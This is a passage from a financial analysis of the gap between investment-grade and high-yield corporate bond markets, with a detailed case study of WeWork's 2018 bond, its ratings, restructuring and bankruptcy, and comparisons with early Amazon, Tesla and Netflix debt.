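A company with one rating of BBB- and another of BB+ therefore has a good reason to hire a third agency. Under Bloomberg's rule, a third rating of BBB- would make its bonds investment grade, and one of BB+ would change nothing. A rating from a smaller agency such as KBRA can count toward insurers' capital charges but not toward a bond's classification in the main indexes.

### Covenants and collateral

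Investment-grade bonds are usually unsecured and have few covenants. The company may agree to limit how much of its property it pledges to other lenders, and to require any company that acquires it to assume the debt. It can generally borrow more, pay dividends and buy other companies without asking bondholders. Its revolving credit line is usually unsecured too, sometimes with a ceiling on leverage.

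High-yield bonds usually restrict additional debt, dividends, asset sales and deals with the company's owners. Many are unsecured and often rank behind bank loans secured by nearly everything the company owns. A common covenant allows new debt only if EBITDA is at least twice the yearly interest. Under this test, Northgate, with EBITDA of $200 million, could owe up to $100 million a year in interest. At 6%, that would support about $1.67 billion of debt, or $1.07 billion more than it has now.

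A company with negative EBITDA fails the test no matter how little it owes. It can still borrow within fixed allowances, called baskets, that it negotiates when it sells the bonds. For a developer like the original Calder, which loses $3 billion a year, the size of those baskets could matter more than a small difference in the coupon. If the covenants count leases as debt, it would also need a basket large enough for the data centres it has promised to rent.

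Some bond terms depend on the issuer's rating. High-yield bonds often suspend many of their covenants if the company becomes investment-grade. Some investment-grade bonds raise the coupon by 25 basis points for each notch the rating falls below the line, counted separately for each of two agencies. On $10 billion of such bonds, a downgrade to BB+ by both agencies would cost the company another $50 million a year. These step-ups protect bondholders but take cash from the borrower just as it is getting into trouble.

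### The size of the two markets

The Wall Street Journal has put the US investment-grade market at $8.6 trillion and the Financial Times at $11.7 trillion. First Trust's *Factoid* (2026) gives the larger figure as the value of all US corporate bonds outstanding in the first quarter of 2026, citing SIFMA, a trade group for the US securities industry. That total includes high-yield and convertible bonds, so it is too high for investment-grade bonds alone. The smaller figure is close to what the investment-grade indexes cover, which excludes speculative-grade debt and many bonds that are small or about to mature. The high-yield indexes cover roughly $1.5 trillion, so the investment-grade market is nearly six times as large when measured by index coverage.

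New bond sales show a similar gap. SIFMA's *Quarterly Report* (2026) puts US corporate bond issuance at $2.22 trillion in 2025 and $733 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Investment-grade bonds made up 75.2% of the second-quarter total (about $551 billion), and high-yield bonds made up 14.3% (about $105 billion). Most of the rest was convertible bonds, which investors can exchange for shares.

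US investment-grade bond sales reached $1.76 trillion by 26 October 2026, just above the previous full-year record of $1.75 trillion, set in 2020, according to Yicai's *美国投资级债券发行规模势创年度纪录 AI支出激增推动企业加大举债* (2026), a Chinese news report. Large technology companies account for part of the increase. Vanguard's figures in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers* show that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold 11% of new US investment-grade bonds in the first seven months of 2026, up from 6% in 2025. Only a company with an investment-grade rating has full access to this market, which is a large part of why Oracle's position just above the line matters.

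High-yield bond sales are growing too, but from a much lower base. MUFG's *Notable Milestones for USD Credit Issuance* (2025) reports $257 billion of dollar high-yield bonds issued in roughly the first nine months of 2025, compared with $1.35 trillion of investment-grade bonds.

### How large one high-yield deal can be

Most high-yield deals are small compared with AI spending. ICMA's *International Corporate High Yield Volume Q2 2026* (2026) lists 183 deals worth $142.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, an average of about $780 million. Calder's $10 billion would be nearly thirteen times that average.

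Companies rated below investment grade can raise billions of dollars in a single bond sale. Sprint, an American phone company, sold $6.5 billion of high-yield bonds in 2013. The French cable company Numericable sold about $10.9 billion in 2014, in dollars and euros, the largest such sale at the time. It was buying SFR, a phone company with millions of subscribers and substantial EBITDA. Investors would not necessarily lend as much to a company that was still losing money.

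One limit comes from the way funds spread their risk. Many high-yield funds measure themselves against an index that caps each borrower at 2% of the total, or about $30 billion in a $1.5 trillion market. Once a company has that much high-yield debt outstanding, more borrowing doesn't increase its weight in the index, and managers who buy more are deliberately betting on one company. The market absorbed roughly $36 billion of Ford's bonds when Ford lost its investment-grade ratings in March 2020, but Ford had sold those bonds over many years, mostly to investment-grade buyers.

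In a strong market, a famous AI developer could probably sell $10 billion of high-yield bonds in one sale, and perhaps somewhat more if it sold in several currencies. A $25 billion high-yield deal would be far harder. That amount equals 24% of all US high-yield issuance in the second quarter of 2026, but only 4.5% of investment-grade issuance. Investment-grade deals of at least $25 billion have become fairly common. Yicai counted nine in the US in 2026 by late October, eight of them by technology companies.

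The high-yield market also shrinks more in bad times. In the third quarter of 2022, when interest rates were rising fast, ICMA's high-yield total was $20.6 billion, from 32 deals. By contrast, MUFG's *Resilient USD Issuance Markets Post Record First Quarter* (2026) shows that the largest quarter ever for dollar investment-grade bonds was the second quarter of 2020, at $724 billion, during the pandemic. The Federal Reserve's promise to buy corporate bonds helped a great deal. A developer that needs new money every year has to worry about quarters like the third quarter of 2022, when finding buyers for a high-yield bond may matter more than its price.

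### What the line costs in interest

FRED's *ICE BofA BBB US Corporate Index Option-Adjusted Spread* gives an average spread of 99 basis points for BBB bonds on 7 September 2026. For BB bonds, YCharts' *US High Yield BB Option-Adjusted Spread* gives 174 basis points on 23 April. "Option-adjusted" means that the calculation allows for the borrower's right to repay early. The gap of 75 basis points is only approximate because the two figures come from different months. Two figures from August 2025 allow a better comparison because they are three days apart. FRED Trends' *ICE BofA BBB US Corporate Index Option-Adjusted Spread* gives 101 basis points and its *ICE BofA BB US High Yield Index Option-Adjusted Spread* gives 181, a gap of 80.

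The long-term averages are much higher: 342 basis points for BB in the YCharts series and 190 for BBB in YCharts' *US Corporate BBB Option-Adjusted Spread*. On $10 billion of debt, the differences come to:

| | BBB spread | BB spread | Extra interest a year at BB |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1.01% | 1.81% | $80 million |
| 2026 (September for BBB, April for BB) | 0.99% | 1.74% | $75 million |
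| Long-term average | 1.90% | 3.42% | $152 million |

These are averages over whole letter grades, so they compare companies about three notches apart. If each notch cost the same, a downgrade from BBB- to BB+ would cost about $25 million a year at recent spreads, but this notch, which crosses the investment-grade line, may well cost more than the others.

Much of the gap between BBB and BB compensates lenders for ordinary default risk. The default rate is about 0.9 percentage points a year higher for BB companies than for BBB companies, based on S&P's five-year averages. If lenders recover 40 cents on the dollar, they would lose about 53 basis points a year more on BB bonds. That leaves only 20 to 30 basis points of the recent gap for everything else, including restrictions on who can buy the bonds and the risk that many companies default at the same time. The same calculation leaves about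 100 basis points of the long-term average gap.

A developer that loses money would probably be rated well below BB, where borrowing costs rise much faster. EconoTimes' *U.S. High-Yield Bond Yield Gap Widens 39 Basis Points Since 2025* (2026) gives average yields of 8.21% for all high-yield bonds and 5.91% for all investment-grade bonds on 20 October 2026. On $10 billion, the difference is $230 million a year. By late November, spreads on CCC bonds had passed 1,200 basis points, according to EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026), while investment-grade spreads had risen by only 11 basis points as share prices fell nearly 10%. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026), Brill, who manages investment-grade portfolios at Invesco, still put the average investment-grade spread in the high 70s of basis points at the end of that month.

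A company with an investment-grade rating can still pay more to borrow than the investment-grade average. BNN Bloomberg's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reports that investors were cautious about AI-related investment-grade bonds but bid eagerly for those of banks and industrial companies. *AI 투자에 美 회사채 발행 역대 최대...올해 1.76조 달러* (정, 2026), a South Korean news report, cites Reuters figures showing a spread of about 115 basis points on AI-related bonds, compared with 78 for the US investment-grade market as a whole. Some of the difference may come from lower ratings or longer bonds. Still, 37 basis points is about half the recent gap between BBB and BB, so an AI developer that reached BBB- should expect to pay more than most companies with the same rating.

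### Does the line itself have an effect?

To test whether investment-grade status itself affects borrowing, economists have looked for cases in which a company's official status changed while its business stayed the same. Comparing BBB- companies with BB+ companies cannot isolate that effect, because investors may know of real differences between them that the ratings miss.

Kisgen and Strahan (2010), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, studied the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2003 decision to recognise the Canadian agency DBRS, which let investors use its ratings to meet regulatory requirements. DBRS had already published those ratings, so the decision gave investors no new information about the companies. Afterwards, yields fell for companies that DBRS rated more highly than other agencies did. They fell by about 39 basis points for each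 notch of difference, or $39 million a year on $10 billion of debt, and the effect was larger near the investment-grade line. This is good evidence that regulation affected prices in 2003, but the effect is probably smaller now because insurers' capital charges jumped more sharply at that line then.

Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2012), in *Tiebreaker*, studied companies that had ratings from both S&P and Moody's and added one from Fitch. When the first two agencies disagreed about whether a bond was investment grade, Fitch's rating could decide it, and bonds that Fitch tipped into investment grade had spreads about 40 basis points lower. Elsewhere on the scale, a Fitch rating made little difference. It also did little to improve predictions of default, which suggests that investors accepted the lower spread more because of the investment-grade label than because of Fitch's analysis.

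Index rules can have a similar effect without any regulator. In 2005 Lehman Brothers began to count Fitch's ratings in its bond indexes, the forerunners of Bloomberg's, and some split-rated bonds became investment-grade though no agency had changed its rating. Chen, Lookman, Schürhoff and colleagues found in *Rating-Based Investment Practices and Bond Market Segmentation* (2014) that these bonds rose in price.

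The line may affect how much companies can borrow and invest, as well as what they pay to borrow. *The Real Consequences of Market Segmentation* (Chernenko and Sunderam, 2012) compares companies just below the line with similar ones just above it. When investors put money into high-yield mutual funds, the companies below the line sold more debt and invested more than those above it. When investors withdrew money, they did less of both. The pattern did not appear at other rating boundaries. But average investment was about the same in both groups, so the main disadvantage for a company near the line may be that it depends on one group of investors whose willingness to lend changes, rather than that it is always short of money.

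*The Response of Corporate Financing and Investment to Changes in the Supply of Credit* (Lemmon and Roberts, 2010) examines what happens when investors in speculative-grade debt pull back sharply. After 1989, speculative-grade lending shrank because Drexel Burnham Lambert, the bank that dominated the market, collapsed and new rules discouraged insurers and savings banks from buying the bonds. Compared with similar companies that the squeeze did not reach, speculative-grade companies cut investment by almost a dollar for every dollar they could no longer borrow. These companies found little replacement money from banks or shareholders. Private credit has since grown from a tiny market into a large one, so companies today have more alternatives, though AI developers need far larger sums than most private lenders can provide alone.

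### Falling across the line

A company that drops from investment grade to speculative grade is called a fallen angel. If many holders of its bonds have to sell at once, the price may fall below what the company's prospects justify and recover once other buyers arrive.

*Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Market* (Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad, 2011) tested this with records of insurers' trades. Insurers held more than a third of investment-grade corporate bonds at the time. Those with less spare capital were more likely to sell downgraded bonds, and bonds held heavily by these insurers fell in price and then partly recovered. The falls were larger when insurers as a group were financially weak and other buyers were short of money. The recovery is consistent with forced selling, since bad news about the company alone would leave the price low.

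*Fallen Angels and Price Pressure* (Ambrose, Cai and Helwege, 2012) disputes how much forced selling lowers bond prices when a company loses its investment-grade rating. A downgrade often arrives with bad news, which lowers prices whether or not anyone has to sell. The paper used share prices to identify downgrades that gave investors little new information, and found little sign of price pressure among them. This finding is compatible with evidence of price pressure if forced selling matters mainly in a crisis, when many companies lose their investment-grade ratings at once and few buyers have cash. Investors also usually see a downgrade coming, and many sell months before it happens.

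Governments can also change the effects of losing an investment-grade rating. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve extended its corporate bond programme to companies that had been investment-grade on 22 March and had since fallen no lower than BB-. Ford qualified because it lost its last investment-grade ratings a few days after that date. A company already rated BB+ on that date did not qualify on the same terms.

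Companies just above the line can also take on too much debt because they can borrow cheaply. In *Exorbitant Privilege?* (2022), Acharya, Banerjee, Crosignani and colleagues studied risky companies that still had BBB ratings. From 2009, the Federal Reserve's bond purchases pushed investors towards higher-yielding investment-grade debt, so these companies could borrow for less than their risk warranted. Many used the money for acquisitions, and rating agencies were slow to downgrade them afterwards. When the pandemic began, these companies suffered more severe downgrades than others.

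## WeWork's 2018 bond

In April 2018 WeWork, a New York company that rented out shared offices, sold its first bond, which was rated well below investment grade. The company's losses in 2017 exceeded its revenue. Three agencies rated the bond, and their ratings differed by up to four notches. WeWork defaulted five years later, so the agencies' reasoning can be compared with what happened.

WeWork leased offices, usually for 10 or 20 years, fitted them out and rented desks to freelancers, small firms and some large companies, often month to month. It started in 2010 and by March 2018 had 234 locations in 22 countries. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, had agreed to invest $4.4 billion in WeWork, and private investors valued it at about $20 billion.

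### The sale

WeWork (2018) announced $702 million of unsecured notes due in 2025 with a coupon of 7.875%, or about $55 million a year in interest. According to Bloomberg's *WeWork Boosts Junk-Bond Deal to $702 Million in Debut Sale*, the company had set out to raise $500 million, received orders for about five times that and brought the pricing forward by a day. It had recently failed to borrow in Israel. Calcalist's *After Cold Shoulder from Israeli Investors, WeWork Turns to U.S. Bond Market* reports that investors there wanted more financial information than WeWork would give.

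The American bond documents showed that WeWork's revenue doubled from $436 million in 2016 to $886 million in 2017, while its net loss grew to $933 million. Axios' *Digging into WeWork's new financial metric* (2018) also lists $2.02 billion of cash at the end of 2017. WeWork brought in $244 million from operations that year but spent $1.5 billion on investments, according to Bloomberg's *WeWork is said to sell $500M of junk bonds in debut sale*. At that rate, its cash would last about a year and a half, not counting the money SoftBank still had to pay in.

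WeWork had promised landlords about $18 billion in rent, more than 25 times what it was borrowing through the bond. Pressman (2018), in *Reviewing the Risks In WeWork's $500 Million Bond Deal*, splits this into $5 billion due through 2022 and $13 billion after that. The payments for 2018 alone were $706 million, 80% of the previous year's revenue. Pressman compares WeWork to a bank that lends for years and borrows by the day, because in a recession WeWork's customers could leave within weeks and it would still owe the rent.

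WeWork had some protection because separate subsidiaries held its leases. In principle, it could close one building and leave that landlord with a claim on a subsidiary that had few assets. Landlords knew this and asked for more security. The Real Deal's *Inherent risk* (2019) found a parent-company guarantee of up to $10.8 million at one New York building, and a guarantee of $8.2 million plus a $7 million deposit at another.

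### From a loss to a profit in three steps

WeWork gave bond investors three measures of its 2017 earnings, each more flattering than the one before. Readers can reconstruct most of the steps from each measure to the next using WeWork's audited accounts, published in 2019.

| 2017 | $ million | Costs left out at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from operations | −932 | |
| EBITDA | −769 | Depreciation and amortisation |
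| Adjusted EBITDA | −193 | Pay in shares, rent not yet due in cash, some unusual items |
| Adjusted EBITDA before growth investments | +49 | Nearly all sales and marketing, and the cost of entering new markets |
| Community-adjusted EBITDA | +233 | General and administrative costs |

The largest step, from ordinary EBITDA to adjusted EBITDA, removes $576 million of costs but gets the least attention. Global Finance's *WeWork Works Bond Market Despite Unusual Accounting Practices* also puts ordinary EBITDA at −$769 million. At least $261 million of the removed costs was pay in shares, and much of the rest was probably rent. In 2019, WeWork defined adjusted EBITDA in two ways, one of which leaves out rent that the company has recorded as a cost but does not yet have to pay.

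Such rent arises because landlords often give a new tenant some months free. Suppose a tenant pays nothing in the first year of a ten-year lease and $1 million in each of the other nine. Accounting rules spread the $9 million evenly, so the tenant records a cost of $0.9 million every year. Leaving out the unpaid part makes the first year look $0.9 million better, but in each later year the tenant pays $0.1 million more than the recorded cost. As long as a company keeps opening buildings, it has many leases in their first year, and its cash rent stays low.

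The next step, from −$193 million to +$49 million, removes $242 million in costs. Pressman says the measure excluded almost all sales and marketing costs. WeWork's audited accounts show $143 million of these in 2017 and another $110 million for "growth and new market development". Together these total $253 million, close to the amount removed.

The last step removes $184 million of general and administrative costs, such as head-office salaries. The accounts list $454 million of these costs, but $261 million of that was the share pay already left out. The remaining $193 million is close to the $184 million removed here. WeWork called the result "community-adjusted" EBITDA. Euromoney's *High-yield bond market* suggested that investors might one day look back on the phrase as they did on the "liar loans" of 2007.

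The measure had defenders. Axios, after talking to WeWork's president, pointed out that it still counted the rent, staff and running costs of every open building and left out only company-wide spending. The columnist Matt Levine made a better argument in Bloomberg View's *WeWork Accounts for Consciousness* (2018). Shareholders care about growth, he wrote, but lenders want to know what happens if growth stops and they end up in charge. They would cut the marketing and the expansion, collect rent from customers and pay rent to landlords. Community-adjusted EBITDA was a rough estimate of what would be left for them, though Levine accepted that even a stripped-down WeWork would need some managers and salespeople. (An AI developer that treats the cost of training its next model as optional is making a similar argument.)

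The accounts weaken this defence. In 2017 WeWork's locations cost $815 million to run, excluding depreciation, so they earned only $71 million before head-office costs. Most of the other $162 million in the community-adjusted figure probably came from rent holidays, which would end once WeWork stopped opening buildings. Some locations were still filling up, so $71 million understates what they could earn when mature. But $71 million was only $16 million more than the $55 million of interest on the notes.

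Levine's test also needs an assumption about revenue. If lenders took over WeWork, they would most likely do so in a recession, when customers were leaving, but the measure used revenue from a boom year. With costs unchanged, an 8% fall in revenue would have wiped out the $71 million.

### Why investors bought it anyway

Investors could have reason to buy the notes without believing in community-adjusted EBITDA. The notes yielded 7.875%, while seven-year US government bonds yielded about 3%. If lenders recovered nothing after a default, the notes would match government bonds on average at a default rate of about 4.5% a year, or about 21% over five years. If lenders recovered 40 cents on the dollar, the five-year break-even rate would rise to about 31%. In S&P's records, 22% of companies rated B- default within five years, so the price was reasonable if WeWork was a weak single-B company.

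WeWork's shareholders also reassured many investors. Levine observed that if the notes had come due the next day, WeWork could have repaid them from cash, and that investors with $20 billion at stake would not readily let it default over $702 million. "Traditional credit metrics don't apply here," Scott Roberts, head of high-yield investments at the fund manager Invesco, said in Bisnow's *WeWork Finds Favor In Debt Market To Tune Of $700M*. But SoftBank had not guaranteed the notes. A high share price helps lenders only if the company can sell shares at that price when it needs money, and it is likely to need money most when investors have lost faith in it.

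The contract gave bondholders little other protection. Its limits on new debt had exceptions that depended on another measure WeWork had devised, "growth-adjusted EBITDA". WeWork's 2019 prospectus gives the minimum growth-adjusted EBITDA as $200 million for 2019, $500 million for 2020, $1 billion for 2021 and $2 billion from 2022. Despite losing $1.9 billion in 2018, WeWork met the minimum in June 2019. Anthony Canale of Covenant Review, a firm that studies bond contracts, had called the adjustments "aggressive" when WeWork issued the notes.

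Banks also ranked ahead of the noteholders, with first claim on nearly everything WeWork owned. By mid-2019 they had issued $1 billion of letters of credit to its landlords, promising to pay them if WeWork did not. An unpaid landlord would normally rank alongside the noteholders, but once a bank had paid the landlord, WeWork owed the bank that amount as secured debt, which ranked ahead of the notes.

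### Three agencies and four notches

| Agency | Paid by WeWork? | Company | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitch | Yes | BB- | BB- |
| S&P | Yes | B | B+ |
| Moody's | No | B3 (equal to B-) | Caa1 (equal to CCC+) |

Moody's accepted that WeWork had billions in cash and rich backers, but its analyst, Edmond DeForest, gave the company a low rating because its growth plans meant profits and free cash flow were probably years away.

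S&P expected WeWork's customer base to become more stable. It forecast that large corporations would fill half of WeWork's desks within two years, up from a quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *WeWork's Unintentional Comedy* by Petition, a newsletter on troubled companies. Large companies are less likely than freelancers to leave in a recession, and they often sign longer contracts.

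When Fitch rated the notes BB-, it evidently assumed that WeWork would start turning growth into profit by August 2019. That month, after WeWork published the prospectus for a planned share sale, Fitch cut the notes three notches to B-. The company was doing worse than expected, and Bloomberg's *WeWork's Biggest Fan Among Ratings Firms Is Finding New Doubts* (2019) quotes Fitch as saying that "it is clear the company is making a choice" to put off higher profits.

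The main disagreement was about WeWork's growth spending. If the company could and would cut that spending when necessary, its losses were partly voluntary, and the earnings from its open buildings were a fair guide to its ability to pay its debts. The losses were the better guide if it would keep spending, or if the buildings would earn little without growth. The 2017 accounts could not show which was true, because WeWork had never stopped growing or been through a recession.

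The agencies also disagreed about how much lenders would recover after a default, which explains more of the gap than the headlines suggested. S&P and Moody's were only one notch apart on the company but three apart on the notes. S&P rated the notes one notch above the company, which on its scale means lenders can expect to recover 70–90%, while Moody's rated them one notch below. Fitch's rating of the company itself was three notches higher than Moody's.

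Analysts who rated mortgages were more worried about WeWork than some of those who rated its bond. The Real Deal read about two dozen reports on mortgage-backed bonds for buildings where WeWork was a tenant. From mid-2017 Kroll, the agency now called KBRA, listed WeWork as a weakness at seven properties because a downturn could leave it unable to pay its rent. S&P's property analysts gave a similar warning in August 2019, while its corporate analysts still rated WeWork's bond B+. The two groups were assessing different risks, since a tenant can leave a building without defaulting on its bonds. But rent was WeWork's largest cost, and if it could not pay its landlords, it was unlikely to keep paying its bondholders.

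### Are paid ratings higher?

WeWork told reporters that it had paid Fitch and S&P for ratings but not Moody's, according to GlobeSt (2018). Moody's gave the lowest rating of the three. It withdrew that rating in August 2018, four months after publishing it, saying that it lacked the information to continue. The same month, WeWork reported a loss of $723 million for the first half of the year, four times its loss a year earlier (Buckley, 2018, *Moody's withdraws WeWork credit rating*).

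Studies of many companies also find that unsolicited ratings, which the rated company has not paid for, are lower than paid ones. *Are Unsolicited Credit Ratings Biased Downward?* (Poon, 2003) compared S&P's ratings of 265 companies in 15 countries from 1998 to 2000. The companies that had not paid also had weaker finances, but this did not explain the whole difference. *Are Unsolicited Credit Ratings Lower?* (Poon and Firth, 2005) found a similar gap in Fitch's ratings of 1,060 banks in 82 countries.

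A lower rating may still be the right one. If agencies mark down companies that don't pay for their ratings, those companies should default less often than paying companies with the same grade. *Rating Opaque Borrowers* (Bannier, Behr and Güttler, 2010) tested this using defaults outside the US from 1996 to 2006, and found the clearest signs of excessive caution for banks, whose accounts are hard for outsiders to read. That would fit an agency guarding against what it can't see at least as well as one punishing a company for not paying.

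Better evidence that who pays affects ratings comes from the 1970s, when the agencies switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers. Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher on average while only Moody's charged issuers, and the gap closed after S&P began charging them too, because S&P's ratings rose. The comparison avoids the problem of weak companies choosing not to pay, because both agencies rated the same bonds. But the data are half a century old, and regulators have since made agencies separate their analysts from the staff who negotiate fees.

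Some companies have accused agencies of using low unsolicited ratings to win business. The best-known complaint came from Hannover Re, a German reinsurer that paid two other agencies but not Moody's. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that Hannover Re's shares lost about $175 million in value within hours when Moody's cut its debt to junk in 2003. The agencies reply that they apply the same criteria whether or not a company pays, and that they issue unsolicited ratings because investors want them. They also say that an analyst who has not seen a company's forecasts has good reason to be careful.

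Companies can also make paid ratings higher on average, even if every analyst is unbiased, because a borrower can usually get a preliminary view from several agencies and then hire those with the most favourable ones. WeWork's ratings are consistent with this kind of selection, but also with bias at S&P and Fitch, or with Moody's having less information.

Investors seem to have agreed with Moody's. The notes fell 1.5 cents on the day Moody's withdrew its rating, to 96.75 cents on the dollar, and yielded 8.52%. The average bond with that yield was rated CCC+ (Boston, 2018, *Moody's Pulls WeWork Credit Ratings, Citing Lack of Information*), which is equivalent to Caa1 on Moody's scale.

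### The failed share sale

| Date | Price per $100 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2018 | 100.00 | Sale |
| 4 May 2018 | 94.90 | Early buyers sell |
| 29 August 2018 | 96.75 | Moody's withdraws its rating |
| 14 August 2019 | 102.50 | WeWork publishes its prospectus; Fitch cuts the notes to B- |
| 4 September 2019 | 103.21 | Highest price |
| 27 September 2019 | 87.75 | S&P has cut the company to B- |
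| 16 October 2019 | 79.70 | WeWork is running short of cash |
| 12 November 2019 | 85.00 | SoftBank has agreed a rescue |

After WeWork published its prospectus in August 2019, Fitch cut its rating because the company had no date for making a profit. The price of the notes rose because bondholders expected WeWork to raise at least $3 billion from new shareholders and then borrow $6 billion from banks, and thought it might repay them early. WeWork had also bought back $33 million of the notes that year, which left $669 million outstanding.

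Share investors then read the same prospectus and balked at the losses and at the power it gave Adam Neumann, the chief executive. WeWork shelved the share sale in September and lost the bank loan with it. S&P cut the company from B to B-, blaming doubts about its ability to raise money and "subpar governance practices" in a statement quoted by Pulse Live Kenya. Bloomberg's *WeWork Yields Soar Over 10% After Rating Cut Deeper Into Junk* reports that the yield on the notes passed 10%. Fitch went further and cut the company to CCC+ within days. Reuters' *Fitch downgrades WeWork's credit rating after aborted IPO* ties that cut to the $9 billion WeWork would no longer receive.

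WeWork's revenue was still growing fast, and no recession had arrived. But in the third quarter it lost $1.25 billion on revenue of $934 million, according to Wolf Street's *Is SoftBank’s Bailout of WeWork Already in Trouble?*, and it could not sustain such losses without new money. The $20 billion of shareholder value that had reassured lenders in 2018 had since risen to $47 billion on paper, but WeWork could not turn it into cash.

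That October, SoftBank stepped in with a package including about $5 billion of new lending and $1.5 billion for shares. By then it had put $10.3 billion into WeWork and written off $9.2 billion (Sherman, 2019, *The Pain From WeWork's Failed IPO Deepens as Bondholders Get Stuck Underwater*). Jesse Rosenthal, an analyst at the debt research firm CreditSights, had told investors to avoid the notes in 2018 but called SoftBank "the wildcard" because it might keep paying and delay the trouble. SoftBank did both, and noteholders kept receiving their interest.

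Much of the rescue money was debt. It included $1.1 billion of secured notes, which ranked ahead of the 2018 notes, and $2.2 billion of unsecured notes, which ranked alongside them. The rescue made default less likely in the near term but reduced what holders of the 2018 notes could expect to recover if WeWork defaulted later.

SoftBank had also offered to buy up to $3 billion of shares from existing holders. It backed out in 2020 as the pandemic closed offices, and WeWork's valuation fell to $2.9 billion, according to the research firm Sacra. SoftBank's withdrawal hurt employees and Neumann more than lenders, because the money would have gone to shareholders, not the company.

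### Exchange and bankruptcy

The pandemic did more damage to WeWork than the recession that analysts had warned about. The share of its desks that were filled fell from 81% in 2017 to 46% at the end of 2020, and had recovered only to 72% by September 2022, according to BondbloX's *WeWork Downgraded to CCC by Fitch*. WeWork finally listed its shares in October 2021 by merging with a listed company, but it kept losing money. Fitch cut the company to CCC and its unsecured notes to CC in December 2022, when it expected EBITDA of about −$445 million for the year and WeWork had $460 million of cash left.

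In the spring of 2023 WeWork asked holders to swap their notes. Latham & Watkins (2023), a law firm that worked on the deal, describes offers for all $669 million of the 2018 notes and $550 million of unsecured notes from SoftBank's rescue. Investors lent WeWork $525 million of new cash for notes with first claim on its assets and a 15% coupon. Most holders of the old notes took new ones with a second claim, a maturity of 2027 and an 11% coupon. WeWork would pay 5% in cash and add the other 6% to the debt. Holders who joined the new lending got about 75 cents of these second-claim notes for each dollar of old notes they gave up, plus some shares.

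S&P treated the swap as a default and lowered WeWork's rating from CC to SD, or selective default (Catacora, 2023, *S&P Drops WeWork's Credit Rating, Again*). The downgrade came almost exactly five years after WeWork issued the notes.

Like many companies that default through an exchange, WeWork soon defaulted again. WeWork (2023) reported a loss of $397 million for the second quarter, on revenue of $844 million. It skipped interest payments in October and filed for bankruptcy on 6 November 2023. In bankruptcy it cancelled or renegotiated most of its leases, which cut its future rent by more than half. It had been unable to make cuts on that scale while it was solvent. It emerged in June 2024 with about $4 billion less debt. Its secured lenders and a new investor, the property software company Yardi, owned nearly all of it.

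Holders of roughly $160 million of the original notes had not exchanged them. They ranked with landlords and other unsecured creditors and got almost nothing. Holders who had exchanged got at most a small stake in the new company. An investor who bought at par in 2018 and never sold or exchanged had collected about $39 of interest on each $100 by May 2023, then lost almost all of the $100. One who instead sold at the peak in September 2019 made about 14% in sixteen months.

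### Which agency came nearest

Moody's was right about WeWork's 2018 bond, but the default alone is weak evidence for that. By S&P's five-year averages, a company at Moody's grade was about 2.7 times as likely to default as one at Fitch's, but still much more likely to survive than default. Someone who thought in 2018 that the two agencies were equally likely to be right should, after the default, have put the chance that Moody's was right at about 73%.

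Moody's correctly expected WeWork to go years without profit or free cash flow. Fitch had expected the company to choose profit over growth, but said in August 2019, before the pandemic, that this was not happening. S&P's forecast about customers was largely coming true, with large organisations holding about 40% of memberships by mid-2019. But when new money stopped, WeWork was losing far more than steadier tenants could make up.

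S&P's clearest mistake was about how much noteholders would recover in a default. Its B+ rating implied that they would get back most of their money, but those who held their notes to the end got almost none. Some of the debt that ranked ahead of them was added after 2018, but the banks already had first claim then, and WeWork already had $18 billion of rent commitments. A company that has to be rescued also often gives its rescuers security over its assets.

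The pandemic makes the result harder to interpret. Without it, WeWork might have cut costs under SoftBank and repaid the notes in 2025, and Moody's would have looked too pessimistic. The crisis of autumn 2019 is the better test because it came before the pandemic. WeWork ran short of cash in a growing economy, eighteen months after the bond sale, and survived only because a shareholder provided money it had no legal duty to provide.

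The case cannot show that WeWork's fees bought higher ratings. The two agencies it paid rated the company two notches apart, and one of them, S&P, rated it only one notch above Moody's, which WeWork did not pay.

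## Earlier loss-making borrowers: Amazon, Netflix, Tesla and the telecom builders

Moody's rated Amazon's 1998 notes Caa2, and Amazon repaid them early. Twenty years later Moody's gave WeWork's bond a higher rating, Caa1, and WeWork defaulted. Netflix and Tesla also sold junk bonds while spending far more cash than they took in, and both later became investment-grade. But many companies that borrowed in the late 1990s to build fibre-optic networks were bankrupt within a few years.

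| Bond | Amount raised | Coupon | Rating at issue | Free cash flow that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, May 1998 | $326 million | 10%, none in cash until 2003 | Caa2 (Moody's) | About zero |
| Amazon, February 1999 | $1.25 billion | 4.75%, convertible | CCC+ (S&P) | −$378 million |
| Amazon, February 2000 | €690 million | 6.875%, convertible | CCC+ (S&P, preliminary) | −$265 million |
| Tesla, August 2017 | $1.8 billion | 5.3% | B3 (Moody's), B- (S&P) | −$3.5 billion |
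| Netflix, April 2018 | $1.9 billion | 5.875% | Ba3 (Moody's), B+ (S&P) | −$3.0 billion |

### Amazon

In early 1998 Amazon had been selling books online for less than three years. It first offered $275 million of notes, partly to repay $75 million of older debt, and then raised $326 million (Amazon, 1998). Amazon would pay no cash interest for the first five years, while the amount it owed grew at 10% a year to $530 million by 2003. Moody's doubted that Amazon would make a profit soon, citing its "very low gross margins", high fixed costs and well-funded rivals, according to Publishers Weekly's *Moody's Cool on Amazon.com's Bond Issue* (1998).

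Investors accepted lower coupons on the next two bonds because they could convert them into shares. Amazon increased the first sale from $500 million to $1.25 billion and set the conversion price 27% above that day's share price (Amazon, 1999). Holders of these notes ranked behind Amazon's other lenders. S&P Global Ratings' *Amazon.com's $1.25B Subordinated Notes Rated 'CCC+';Outlook Developing* (1999) put the notes two notches below Amazon's own B rating.

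Amazon published the *Prospectus Supplement* for its third bond, in euros, a few weeks before technology shares peaked in March 2000. According to Publishers Weekly (2000), Moody's was still doubtful, saying that several measures of productivity had fallen during 1999, and an analyst at PaineWebber thought Amazon wanted a buffer against further losses.

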